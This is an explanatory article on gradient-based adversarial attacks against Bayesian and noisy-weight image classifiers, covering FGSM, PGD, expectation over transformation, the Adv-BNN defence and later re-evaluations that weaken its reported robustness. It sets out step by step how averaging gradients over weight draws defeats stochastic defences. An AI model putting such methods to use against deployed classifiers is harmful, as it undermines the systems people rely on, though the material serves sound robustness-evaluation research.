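# Stochastic defences and gradient-based adversarial attacks on Bayesian neural networks

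## Networks with random weights and the attacks made on them

A neural network classifier takes an input such as a photograph and returns a probability for each class the input might belong to. It computes these probabilities in layers, using numbers called weights, and ordinary training gives each weight a single value. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead has a probability distribution over its weights, and every prediction uses weights drawn at random from that distribution. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) traces the idea to work by MacKay in 1992 and Neal in 1995. Its purpose was to measure uncertainty. If different draws of the weights give different predictions for an input, the training data probably did not determine which class is correct.

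Several research groups later proposed using random weights for a second purpose, to protect classifiers against tiny, deliberately chosen input changes that can make them fail. The network can be a full BNN or an ordinary network with noise added to its weights. An attacker works out a harmful change for one version of the network, but a different version then classifies the altered input. Attackers respond by averaging over many versions before choosing the change. How much protection remains depends on what the attacker averages and how the defender turns random outputs into a single answer.

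### Adversarial examples, FGSM and PGD

Suppose a network correctly classifies an input $x$ with true class $y$. An adversarial example is a nearby input $x+\delta$ that the network misclassifies. "Nearby" commonly means that no coordinate changes by more than $\epsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. For an image, the coordinates are pixel values, here scaled from 0 to 1. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) used the customary values of $\epsilon$, which are 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8/255, or eight brightness steps, for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after an attack with a given $\epsilon$.

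The attacker looks for the allowed change to the input that makes the network's loss as large as possible. For classification, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, $L(x,y) = -\log p(y\mid x)$, which grows as the probability of the true class falls. Attackers cannot compute the exact maximum for a deep network, so they approximate it using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels, which is calculated in the same way as the gradient with respect to the weights during training.

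Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the cheapest approximation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Near $x$ the loss is roughly linear, $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L$. Under the bound on each coordinate, the largest value of the linear term comes from moving every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own partial derivative:

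$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The gain is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and average weight size $m$, it is $\epsilon m n$, so a change too small to see in any one pixel adds up over thousands of them. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Training the same kind of network on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%. Training it on digits with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise. Zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so it rarely resembles the direction an attacker would choose.

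Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times at a smaller size $\alpha$, recomputing the gradient after each move. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ moves any point that has left the allowed region back to its edge. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also trained networks on PGD examples, a procedure known as adversarial training, and reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Feng and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, they judged adversarial training the only approach whose empirical robustness at the usual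 perturbation sizes had lasted.

### From a prior to a predictive mean

A BNN begins with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights chosen before any training. The data $D$ enter through the likelihood $p(D\mid w)$, which scores how well each setting of the weights explains them. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, $p(w\mid D) \propto p(D\mid w)\,p(w)$. To classify an input, the network averages its predicted probabilities over the posterior:

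$$\bar p(y\mid x) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y\mid x,w_s).$$

Each $w_s$ is one random draw of all the network's weights, and $\bar p$ is the predictive mean. The predicted class is the one with the largest mean probability.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a modern network, so the literature on attacks relies on three approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density and records its positions. If run for long enough, it yields draws from the true posterior, but this takes a lot of computation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) needed up to tens of thousands of passes over the training data for a single draw, on 512 specialised processors.

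Variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions. The usual choice is an independent Gaussian for each weight, as in Bayes by Backprop, which *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced. Each weight then needs a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of parameters, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes.

Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout switches off random units during training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that this training can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference, which justifies continuing to switch off random units at prediction and averaging several runs.

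These approximations can give different predictions. Izmailov and colleagues found that a handful of ordinary networks trained separately came closer to HMC's predictions than standard variational inference did. An attack that defeats a variational BNN might therefore fail against the exact posterior, and a theorem about the exact posterior may not apply to a deployed variational network.

A network with Gaussian noise on its weights has no posterior unless its designer derives one, but an attacker can treat it like a Bayesian neural network (BNN). Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, define BNNs, dropout networks and networks with injected noise all as functions of an input and a random vector, with the expected output as the prediction. The attacker only needs to sample the random vector and differentiate the function.

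### What the attacker knows, and when gradients mislead

Claims of robustness mean little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and may do. The usual threat model for stochastic defences is a white-box attack with hidden draws. The attacker knows the architecture, the training method and the full distribution of the weights or noise, and can sample from that distribution at will, but does not know which draws the defender will make when the altered input arrives. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied this model to nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. Seven of the nine depended on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples existed but the gradients an attacker would naturally compute did not lead to them. New attacks broke six of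 the seven completely and the other partially.

Obfuscation took three forms in their cases. Some defences contained steps with no usable derivative, or with numerical faults that corrupted it. Others chained so many computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded. In randomised defences the gradient itself became random, so that one draw gave a poor estimate of the direction that would work on average. Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious:

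- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- an attack without access to gradients does better than one with it;
- random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- success does not rise with $\epsilon$, or stays below 100% when $\epsilon$ has no limit.

The last symptom is the easiest to check. An attacker who can replace the whole image can always cause an error, so any remaining accuracy means the attack has failed.

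### Expectation over transformation

Attackers deal with random gradients using expectation over transformation (EOT), a method developed for a different problem. Adversarial images tended to stop working when they were printed and photographed from another angle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) treated the angle, lighting and camera noise as random transformations $t$, and optimised a single image to fool the classifier on average over all of them. Across 1,000 test images, the classifier gave the altered image the attacker's chosen label under 96.4% of random transformations on average. They also printed a plastic turtle with an adversarial texture. Out of 100 photographs of it, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle and 2 as a turtle.

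Both papers appeared at the same machine learning conference in 2018, and *Obfuscated Gradients* used the method to attack defences. The earlier work dealt with randomness in the world. A stochastic defence such as a BNN has randomness inside the classifier, and the attacker can average over it in the same way.

1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within $\epsilon$ of it.
2. Sample $k$ sets of weights from the network's distribution.
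3. Run the current input through all $k$ networks and combine their outputs into one objective.
4. Differentiate that objective with respect to the input, take a small signed step, and project back into the allowed region.
5. Throw the weights away, sample $k$ new ones and repeat from step 3.
6. Hand the final input to the defender, who classifies it with separate draws.

Under mild smoothness conditions, the derivative of an expectation equals the expectation of the derivatives, so an attacker can estimate the true gradient by averaging sampled gradients. Drawing fresh samples in step 5 keeps the attacker from tailoring the input to one particular set. The attack requires a moderate amount of computation. Feng and colleagues used ten draws and 40 steps, or 400 gradient calculations per image. More draws per step generally strengthen the attack, as *DRIFT* (2025) showed with 5, 10 and 20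 draws.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how large the difference can be. Stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off neurons at random, had been tested by its designers only against one-step attacks. Summing the gradient over ten draws at every step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at $\epsilon = 0.031$. A second defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had thought it computationally impossible to attack over the full range of random choices. EOT reduced its accuracy to 0%, compared with 32.8% under the designers' own strongest attack. EOT is still part of the standard test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a new randomised defence, reports results against PGD with five draws per step and a randomised version of AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks.

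### The loss of the average and the average of the losses

In step 3, the attacker can either average the predicted probabilities and compute one loss from the result (the loss of the average), or compute a loss for every draw and take the mean (the average of the losses). Published work uses the name EOT for both. The turtle experiments maximised an average of log-probabilities, so they used the average of the losses. The formula in *Obfuscated Gradients* averages the classifier's output. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) defines FGSM on a BNN using the average of the per-draw loss gradients. Feng and colleagues advise attacking the loss of the average, and describe averaging the gradients as a weaker attack whenever the loss is convex.

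Däubener and Fischer point out that the two gradients coincide when the loss is linear in the network's output, as with the margin between the true class and one fixed rival. Cross-entropy is not linear, and a short calculation gives the difference. Write $p_s$ for the probability that draw $s$ assigns to the true class, and $g_s = -\nabla_x \log p_s$ for that draw's own loss gradient. Then $\nabla_x p_s = -p_s g_s$, and the loss of the average has gradient

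$$\nabla_x\Big(-\log \tfrac{1}{S}\sum_s p_s\Big) \;=\; -\frac{\sum_s \nabla_x p_s}{\sum_r p_r} \;=\; \sum_s \frac{p_s}{\sum_r p_r}\; g_s .$$

For the average of the losses the gradient is simply

$$\nabla_x\Big(\tfrac{1}{S}\sum_s -\log p_s\Big) \;=\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_s g_s .$$

The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss weights each draw's gradient by the probability that the draw still assigns to the true class, whereas the gradient of the average loss weights all draws equally. The two gradients are identical when all draws assign the true class the same probability, so the choice of loss matters only to the extent that these probabilities differ.

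Suppose there are two classes and two draws, with true-class probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so one draw is confidently right and the other is already wrong. The loss of the average gives their gradients weights 0.9 and 0.1, while the average of the losses gives each 0.5. The gradients also differ in size. Each is $g_s = -(1-p_s)\nabla_x z_s$, where $z_s$ is the log-odds of the true class, so the factor $1-p_s$ makes the gradient small for a draw that is confidently right and large for one that is wrong. Measured in log-odds, the loss of the average therefore puts equal weight on both draws ($0.9\times0.1$ and $0.1\times0.9$). The average of the losses puts a weight of 0.45 on the draw that is already wrong, nine times as much as the 0.05 it puts on the draw that is right.

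The next table compares two moves the attacker might make from this position. Both change one draw's log-odds by a similar amount, 2.2 for the first and 2.4 for the second.

| Position | True-class probabilities | Predictive mean | Loss of the average | Average of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Weaken the correct draw | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
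| Push the wrong draw further | 0.9 and 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.79 | 2.36 |

An attacker who maximises the average of the losses over the draws tends to push a draw that is already wrong further, although this hardly moves the predictive mean. The effort can be entirely wasted. Suppose two draws give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and a third gives it a much lower one, so that the predictive mean is 0.63. Driving the third draw's probability to zero sends the average of the losses to infinity but lowers the mean only to 0.6, so the network still answers correctly.

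Jensen's inequality gives the general relation. The function $-\log$ is convex, so its value at an average never exceeds the average of its values:

$$-\log\Big(\tfrac{1}{S}\sum_s p_s\Big) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{S}\sum_s -\log p_s .$$

At any given input, then, the loss of the average is at most the average of the losses. An input that makes the loss of the average large also makes the average of the losses large, but the converse can fail, as the three-draw case shows. With two classes, the predictive mean is wrong exactly when the loss of the average exceeds $\log 2$. An attacker who found the true maximum of the loss of the average would therefore find an adversarial example whenever one existed. Maximising the average of the losses does not guarantee this.

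The inequality compares the two objectives at the same input, so it does not establish that PGD on the loss of the average beats PGD on the average of the losses for every network and image. Two finite searches may end at different inputs, and on an irregular loss surface the search with the less suitable objective may reach a better point. For very small $\epsilon$, however, the signed step on the loss of the average is the best linear step for lowering the predictive mean for the true class, because the gradients of the two quantities point in exactly opposite directions. Feng and colleagues' advice is sound as a default for attacks on a predictive mean, though convexity alone does not prove it. With one draw per step the two objectives are the same formula, and an attacker who takes many small steps with one fresh draw each is in effect climbing the average of the losses.

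### What it would mean for randomness to survive

*Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that, with random preprocessing, the predictive mean over all possible draws is a fixed function of the input. The same is true of random weights, and EOT targets this averaged function. The averaged classifier can still resist attack if it has few adversarial examples within $\epsilon$, but that resistance comes from the shape of the function. The attacker's ignorance of future draws matters only through the sampling error that remains because both sides use finitely many draws.

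A defender may instead classify each input with a single fresh draw of the weights. Robust accuracy is then the probability that a random draw classifies the altered input correctly. Single-draw and averaged predictions differ even without an attack. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers*, put randomly scaled layers into an image classifier. At the strongest noise, its accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, was 72.93% with one draw per image, 77.75% with the average of 50 draws, and 77.96% with the random factors fixed at their mean. Under attack, the two methods can give different answers. If three equally likely draws give the true class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1 in a two-class problem, the predictive mean is 0.4 and the averaged answer is wrong, but a single draw is right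 two times out of three.

Against the single-draw predictor, the attacker aims to raise the share of draws that err, and both EOT objectives are smooth substitutes for that share. Hiding the draw gives the defender some advantage here. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) measured this advantage for defences that clean an image with a random generative process before classifying it. The EOT gradient had a mean correlation of only 0.17 with the gradient an attacker would use if they knew the defender's random choices in advance. The paper concludes that EOT resembles an attack prepared on one model and transferred to another. That description is fair, but the threat model excludes attackers who know the coming draws, and the low correlation does not show that a better attack exists without that knowledge.

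The scoring rule can shift the result as much as the attack does. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also reported results under a strict rule that counted an attack as successful only if the classifier erred on all ten runs. If draws are independent, an input that fools 90% of them passes that test about 35% of the time, so the rule favours the defender. Stochastic activation pruning still fell below 10% accuracy. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) found that scoring a defence on a single random run gives estimates with high variance. When it reclassified adversarial images from an earlier attack under its own protocol, robust accuracy was substantially higher than originally reported. Repeated attempts also help the attacker when the defender answers each query with one fresh draw. An altered image that fools only one draw in five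 has a 0.89 probability of succeeding at least once in ten submissions.

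## Adv-BNN and the attack that averages gradients

A network can use both random weights and adversarial training as defences. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, trained a Bayesian neural network on adversarial examples, hoping the randomness would add to the protection. Random self-ensemble, an earlier defence by two of the same authors, added Gaussian noise of a preset size between layers. Adv-BNN instead adds the noise to the weights, and training sets its size separately for each weight.

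### Training against an attacker who cannot see the draw

As in Bayes by Backprop, each weight has an independent Gaussian, here with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\exp(s_i)$. The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero. Ordinary variational inference picks $\mu$ and $s$ to make the training labels probable on average over draws, minus a penalty for moving far from the prior. Liu and colleagues put an attacker inside this objective:

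$$\max_{\mu,s}\;\; \sum_i \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q_{\mu,s}}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i+\delta_i,w)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\mu,s}\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

Here $q_{\mu,s}$ is the weight distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far it lies from the prior. For each image the attacker chooses one change $\delta_i$ that does the most damage on average over all draws, which amounts to maximising the average of the losses. Training alternates between the two players:

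1. Run PGD on a batch of images for ten steps, with $\epsilon = 8/256$ on CIFAR-10, and keep the altered images.
2. Draw a fresh set of weights, $w = \mu + \exp(s)\odot\xi$, where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\odot$ multiplies element by element.
3. Compute the cross-entropy on the altered images and add the KL penalty, scaled by a factor $\alpha$ of at most 1.
4. Differentiate through step 2 to get gradients for $\mu$ and $s$, update both, and move to the next batch.

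The result is not an approximate posterior in the usual sense, because the altered images in the likelihood depend on the weight distribution being trained. Theorems about the posterior on clean data therefore do not apply to it. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) formally defines a similar object for linear models, called an adversarially robust posterior, by replacing the usual loss with its adversarial version.

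Liu and colleagues also gave a reason why noise might help a network that already has adversarial training. To first order, the worst-case loss is $L(x,y) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|$, so adversarial training penalises large input gradients at the training images. On CIFAR-10 those gradients remain large at test images, and the researchers hoped that random weights would make them smaller there too. If this regularisation argument is right, the benefit should remain even when an attacker averages out the noise.

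### One draw per step

Liu and colleagues (2019) reported large gains in accuracy under PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, at a distortion of 0.035, Adv-BNN scored 45.4% and ordinary adversarial training 31.1%, a difference given as 14 points in the abstract of the conference version. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images, the scores were 37.6% and 27.4% at the same distortion. On 143 classes of ImageNet, they were 39.3% and 23.0% at a distortion of 0.01. Accuracy on clean images fell by between 0.6 and 3.3 points.

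These numbers come from a PGD attack that draws one new set of weights at each step. Liu and colleagues expected the noise to cancel over many steps by the law of large numbers. They checked this by raising the number of steps from 20 to as many as 1,000, and accuracy hardly changed.

The law of large numbers would help if the steps shrank over time, but they have a fixed size. Suppose, as a simplification, that the expected gradient stays constant and a single draw gives the correct sign for some pixel 60% of the time. With steps of 2/255 and a limit of 9/255 (about 0.035), the pixel moves back and forth across a range nine steps wide, drifting slightly towards the harmful edge. Its average shift levels off at only about 60% of the full harmful shift after roughly a hundred steps. If the attacker averages ten draws before each step, and the noise in the gradient is Gaussian, the sign is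 correct 79% of the time and the average shift rises to 92%. Either attack would show a plateau at 1,000 steps.

### Zimmermann's comment

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, made exactly this change. Averaged PGD replaces the gradient from one draw with an estimate of the expected gradient:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \eta\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(x^t,y;w_{t,j})\Big), \qquad w_{t,j}\sim q_{\mu,s}.$$

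Here $\eta$ is the step size and $k$ is the number of draws. Because the attack averages gradients over these draws, it is a form of expectation over transformation. Zimmermann wrote the update with an exact expectation and without the sign function, and did not state how many draws went into each average.

The test used the STL-10 networks that Liu and colleagues had released. Zimmermann reproduced their published results, with 40 draws per prediction, then attacked the same networks for 150 steps at two radii. More steps did not make the attack more successful. Zimmermann also trained a new Adv-BNN on examples from averaged PGD and retuned the ordinary adversarially trained network, which raised the ordinary network's robust accuracy above the published baseline. Averaging does not apply to an ordinary network because it has only one gradient.

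| Network (STL-10) | No attack | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on averaged PGD | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Most of Adv-BNN's original advantage came from the weak attack. At 0.035, Adv-BNN led the published baseline by 10.2 points. Averaging gradients in the attack cuts that lead to 2.9 points, and also retuning the baseline puts Adv-BNN 0.3 points behind. At 0.07, averaging cuts the lead from 14.1 points to 1.6, and retuning puts Adv-BNN 2.2 points behind.

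However, retuning reduced the baseline's accuracy on clean images from the published 63.2% to 53.9%. At the smaller radius, Adv-BNN was about as robust as the retuned network, and its clean accuracy was six percentage points higher. Random weights may therefore have improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, even if they did not increase robustness.

The last row of the table comes closest to a fair comparison, because its clean accuracy is within a point of the baseline's. Zimmermann wrote that one could dismiss its small advantage as a product of hyperparameter choices. That doubt is well founded at 0.035, where the advantage is 0.6 points and, if Zimmermann used all 8,000 test images, sampling error alone gives the difference a standard error of about 0.7 points. The 2.6-point advantage at 0.07 is five standard errors, so the choice of test images does not explain it. Hyperparameters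 or chance variation in training still could, since the table has one network per row.

Faults in the published code kept Zimmermann from testing Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143, so Zimmermann did not check the headline gain of 14 points. Liu and colleagues appear not to have published a reply.

### The CIFAR-10 figure under averaging

Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues later ran the missing test in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk* (2022), which also introduced their own defence, IG-BNN. They used the same VGG architecture and 20 attack steps, but averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) also used ten draws, because more had brought no significant gain against other stochastic defences.

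| CIFAR-10, by distortion | 0 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.3% | 58.3% | 31.1% | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| Adv-BNN, one draw per step (Liu and colleagues) | 79.7% | 68.7% | 45.4% | 26.9% | 18.6% |
| Adv-BNN, ten draws per step (Doan and colleagues) | 79.7% | 64.2% | 37.7% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| IG-BNN, ten draws per step | 83.6% | 75.5% | 50.2% | 26.8% | 16.9% |

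At 0.035, Adv-BNN's gain over adversarial training shrinks from 14.3 points to 6.6, and at 0.07 Adv-BNN does worse. Even 6.6 points may overstate the gain. The adversarial training figures match those of Liu and colleagues at every distortion, so this baseline was not retuned, and retuning closed the gap on STL-10. On STL-10, Doan and colleagues measured 31.4% and 9.1% for Adv-BNN at the two radii, close to Zimmermann's 30.3% and 8.6%.

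One evaluation found a much smaller effect. *Learn2Perturb* (Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues, 2020) attacked an Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10 with 80 draws per step, and its accuracy was 51.19%. *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020) quotes 53.6% from the same group for a ResNet-18 Adv-BNN under ordinary PGD. A fall of about two points would make sense if that network had learned little weight noise, because the gradient from one draw would then be close to the average. The damage from averaging evidently depends on the trained network.

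### Later ways of training a BNN on attacks

IG-BNN replaces Adv-BNN's independent Gaussians with ten complete sets of weights, called particles. Stein variational gradient descent fits each particle to the data while pushing the particles apart. IG-BNN is also trained to have similar information gain, a measure of how much the particles disagree about an image, on clean and altered images. On STL-10 at a perturbation size of 0.035, robust accuracy was 31.4% with Gaussians, 36.6% with particles and 48.2% with both changes.

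The theorem that the paper's title refers to gives little support to the second change. It bounds the gap between clean and adversarial risk by an expression that grows with the difference in information gain. The proof already reaches a smaller bound without that term, so adding it only loosens the guarantee. The support for information gain comes from the experiment. In it, the attack's success had levelled off after 20 steps, and a black-box attack did worse than the gradient attack, as expected when gradients are informative.

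Another approach treats the attacker as part of the probability model. Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, alternated between sampling altered data given the weights and sampling weights given the altered data. The first step favours data with a high loss, and the second favours weights with a low loss. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, proved that no joint distribution has both sampling rules as its conditionals. The procedure may still produce useful networks, but they are not samples from a posterior.

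Arce and colleagues instead define an explicit distribution over altered inputs, $p(x'\mid x,w)$, and average the likelihood over it during training. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which this distribution always returns the worst input and a single best estimate replaces the posterior. They tested this on MNIST with a small convolutional BNN, limiting the Euclidean length ($L_2$ norm) of each perturbation to 2 instead of limiting the change to each pixel. Besides one-step and 50-step PGD, they used an attack that maximises the entropy of the prediction, and PGD+, from Feng and colleagues, which uses 25 steps on the loss and 25 on entropy.

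| Training of the BNN (MNIST) | Clean | One-step PGD | 50-step PGD | PGD+ | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 96% | 32% | 6% | 53% | 89% |
| Clean and one-step attacked images | 87% | 44% | 14% | 60% | 79% |
| The same, with Gaussian noise added to the attacks | 96% | 81% | 67% | 84% | 93% |
| A mixture of noise and three one-step attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% | 87% | 94% |

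The 50-step attack is the strongest in every row, so it is the best test of each defence. The 14% in the second row is a poor guide to what adversarial training can do, because that network trained on one-step attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained on multi-step PGD. Its low clean accuracy also suggests a weak baseline. The same pattern appeared in regression on a wine-quality dataset, where 50-step PGD raised the typical prediction error of the undefended BNN from 0.75 to 15.19. The same attack raised the error from 0.79 to 0.90 for a BNN trained against a second network that generated attacks.

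### Training and randomness as separate causes

Random weights alone did very little to improve robustness. Liu and colleagues found that a BNN without adversarial training was no more robust than an ordinary network. Adversarial examples made on either network did about 85% as much damage to the other as a direct attack. The undefended BNN of Arce and colleagues kept only 6% accuracy under 50-step PGD. All their networks were BNNs, so the rise to 70% is due to the training. The noise that helped was added to the training images, and an ordinary network could be trained with it too.

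Randomness could help an adversarially trained BNN in two ways. It may act as a regulariser during training, as Liu and colleagues argued, and it may hide the exact network from the attacker at prediction. The 6.6 points that Adv-BNN kept on CIFAR-10 could come from either effect, from averaging several networks, or from the untuned baseline. The defender could isolate the effect of hiding by picking 20 sets of weights once, publishing them and using them for every prediction. This would remove the hiding but keep the regularisation and the averaging.

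IG-BNN is already close to that arrangement. Doan and colleagues used the same ten particles for prediction and for computing the attack, so the attacker faced a fixed ensemble and had access to all of it. An attack on a single particle reduced that particle's accuracy to 0% at a distortion of 0.015, but many of the altered images did not fool the others. Any protection IG-BNN has comes from adversarial training and from disagreement among its particles.

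*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) applied the fixed-draw test to three randomised defences, none of them a BNN. Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, was as robust with fixed noise as with fresh noise once about five copies voted. A defence that refines a noisy image with an energy-based model also behaved almost identically either way. The third defence, which cleans images with a diffusion model, fell from 88% robust accuracy to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but reached 83% when it alternated between two patterns and matched the original with three. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of its robustness came from the cleaning. The 21-point drop with one pattern is harder to interpret, because fixing the noise both removes a real obstacle to the attack and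 gives the attacker an exact gradient.

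## What a Taylor expansion says about a network with noisy weights

Adv-BNN combined random weights with adversarial training, so it is hard to tell what the randomness contributed. A simpler defence adds fresh zero-mean Gaussian noise to a trained network's weights for every prediction. A Taylor expansion in the weights gives an approximate formula for the averaged output, and so for the gradient that an attacker estimates with expectation over transformation (EOT). Defenders and attackers can both find support in that formula, but it rests on assumptions that a large network may not meet.

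### The expansion and its average

Let $f(x,w)$ be any single number that the network computes from an input $x$ and weights $w$. It could be a logit (a class score before conversion to a probability), a class probability or the loss. Add noise $u$ with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and expand around $w$:

$$f(x,w+u) = f(x,w) + \nabla_w f(x,w)^\top u + \tfrac12\,u^\top H(x)\,u + R.$$

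Here $H(x)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ with respect to the weights, and $R$ collects the higher-order terms. Averaging over the noise removes the linear term, because $u$ has mean zero. The quadratic term is a sum of products $H_{ij}u_iu_j$, and the average of $u_iu_j$ is $\Sigma_{ij}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_u f(x,w+u) = f(x,w) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H(x)\Sigma\big) + \mathbb{E}R.$$

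If every weight has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the middle term is $\tfrac12\sigma^2$ times the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Dropping the remainder and differentiating with respect to the input gives

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_u f \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x,w) + \tfrac12\,\nabla_x\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H(x)\Sigma\big).$$

The leading term is the input gradient of the mean-weight network, in which every weight is set to its average. The other term is a curvature correction.

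The gradient from a single draw also has a random part. To first order, the gradient is $\nabla_x f(x,w) + Ju$, where $J$ holds the mixed derivatives of $f$ with respect to pixels and weights. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) also derives this form. The random part $Ju$ has mean zero and covariance $J\Sigma J^\top$, and averaging $k$ draws divides that covariance by $k$. EOT therefore converges on the mean-weight gradient plus the curvature correction, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$. In the earlier example, averaging ten draws raised the chance of a correct sign from 60% to 79%, and averaging a hundred would raise it to 99%.

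The choice of $f$ decides which attack the formula describes. Setting $f$ to the loss gives the average of the losses, and setting it to the true class's probability $p$ gives the predictive mean. To second order, the average of the losses exceeds the loss of the average by

$$\tfrac12\,g^\top\Sigma\,g, \qquad g = \nabla_w \log p,$$

which is half the variance that the noise causes in $\log p$. This is the gap in Jensen's inequality, written for small noise.

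### How each side can read the formula

A defender can argue that, because the gradient is partly random, an attacker who uses one draw of the weights may move many pixels the wrong way, and the defender will classify the result with a different draw. A second argument relies on the curvature term. Averaging over weight noise blends similar functions, which smooths out sharp peaks and narrow valleys. This might remove some adversarial examples if they occupy small irregular regions.

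An attacker can handle both the random part and the curvature correction by averaging gradients over enough weight draws. Averaging cancels the random part at a known rate, so the noise only adds computation. The curvature correction is a fixed function of the input, so the averaged gradient includes its gradient. The remaining term in the expansion is the mean-weight gradient, which an attacker can compute in one pass without sampling.

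The defence therefore works only if the curvature term changes which class scores highest within the allowed distance of the input. Shrinking the output or its gradient is not enough, because FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient component.

### Three examples

The function $f(x,w) = \sin(wx)$, with one weight and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, has an exact answer. Its second derivative in $w$ is $-x^2\sin(wx)$, so the expansion gives $\sin(wx)\,(1-\sigma^2x^2/2)$. The true average is $\sin(wx)\,e^{-\sigma^2x^2/2}$. The approximation depends only on $\sigma x$:

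| $\sigma x$ | Exact factor | Second-order factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99501 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.135 | −1 |

At $\sigma x = 0.1$ the true output and the truncated formula agree to four decimal places. At $\sigma x = 2$ the true output has shrunk to about a seventh of its noise-free value, while the truncated formula gives the full noise-free value with the wrong sign.

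Suppose a classifier assigns classes by the sign of the averaged output. The exact factor is always positive, so noise of any size leaves the boundary between the classes unchanged. The noise flattens the output without making the classifier any harder to fool. The attacker needs more samples to estimate the average, but so does the defender, who needs the same average to classify the input. At a peak of the sine with $\sigma x = 2$, the standard error after about 26 draws is still as large as the true average.

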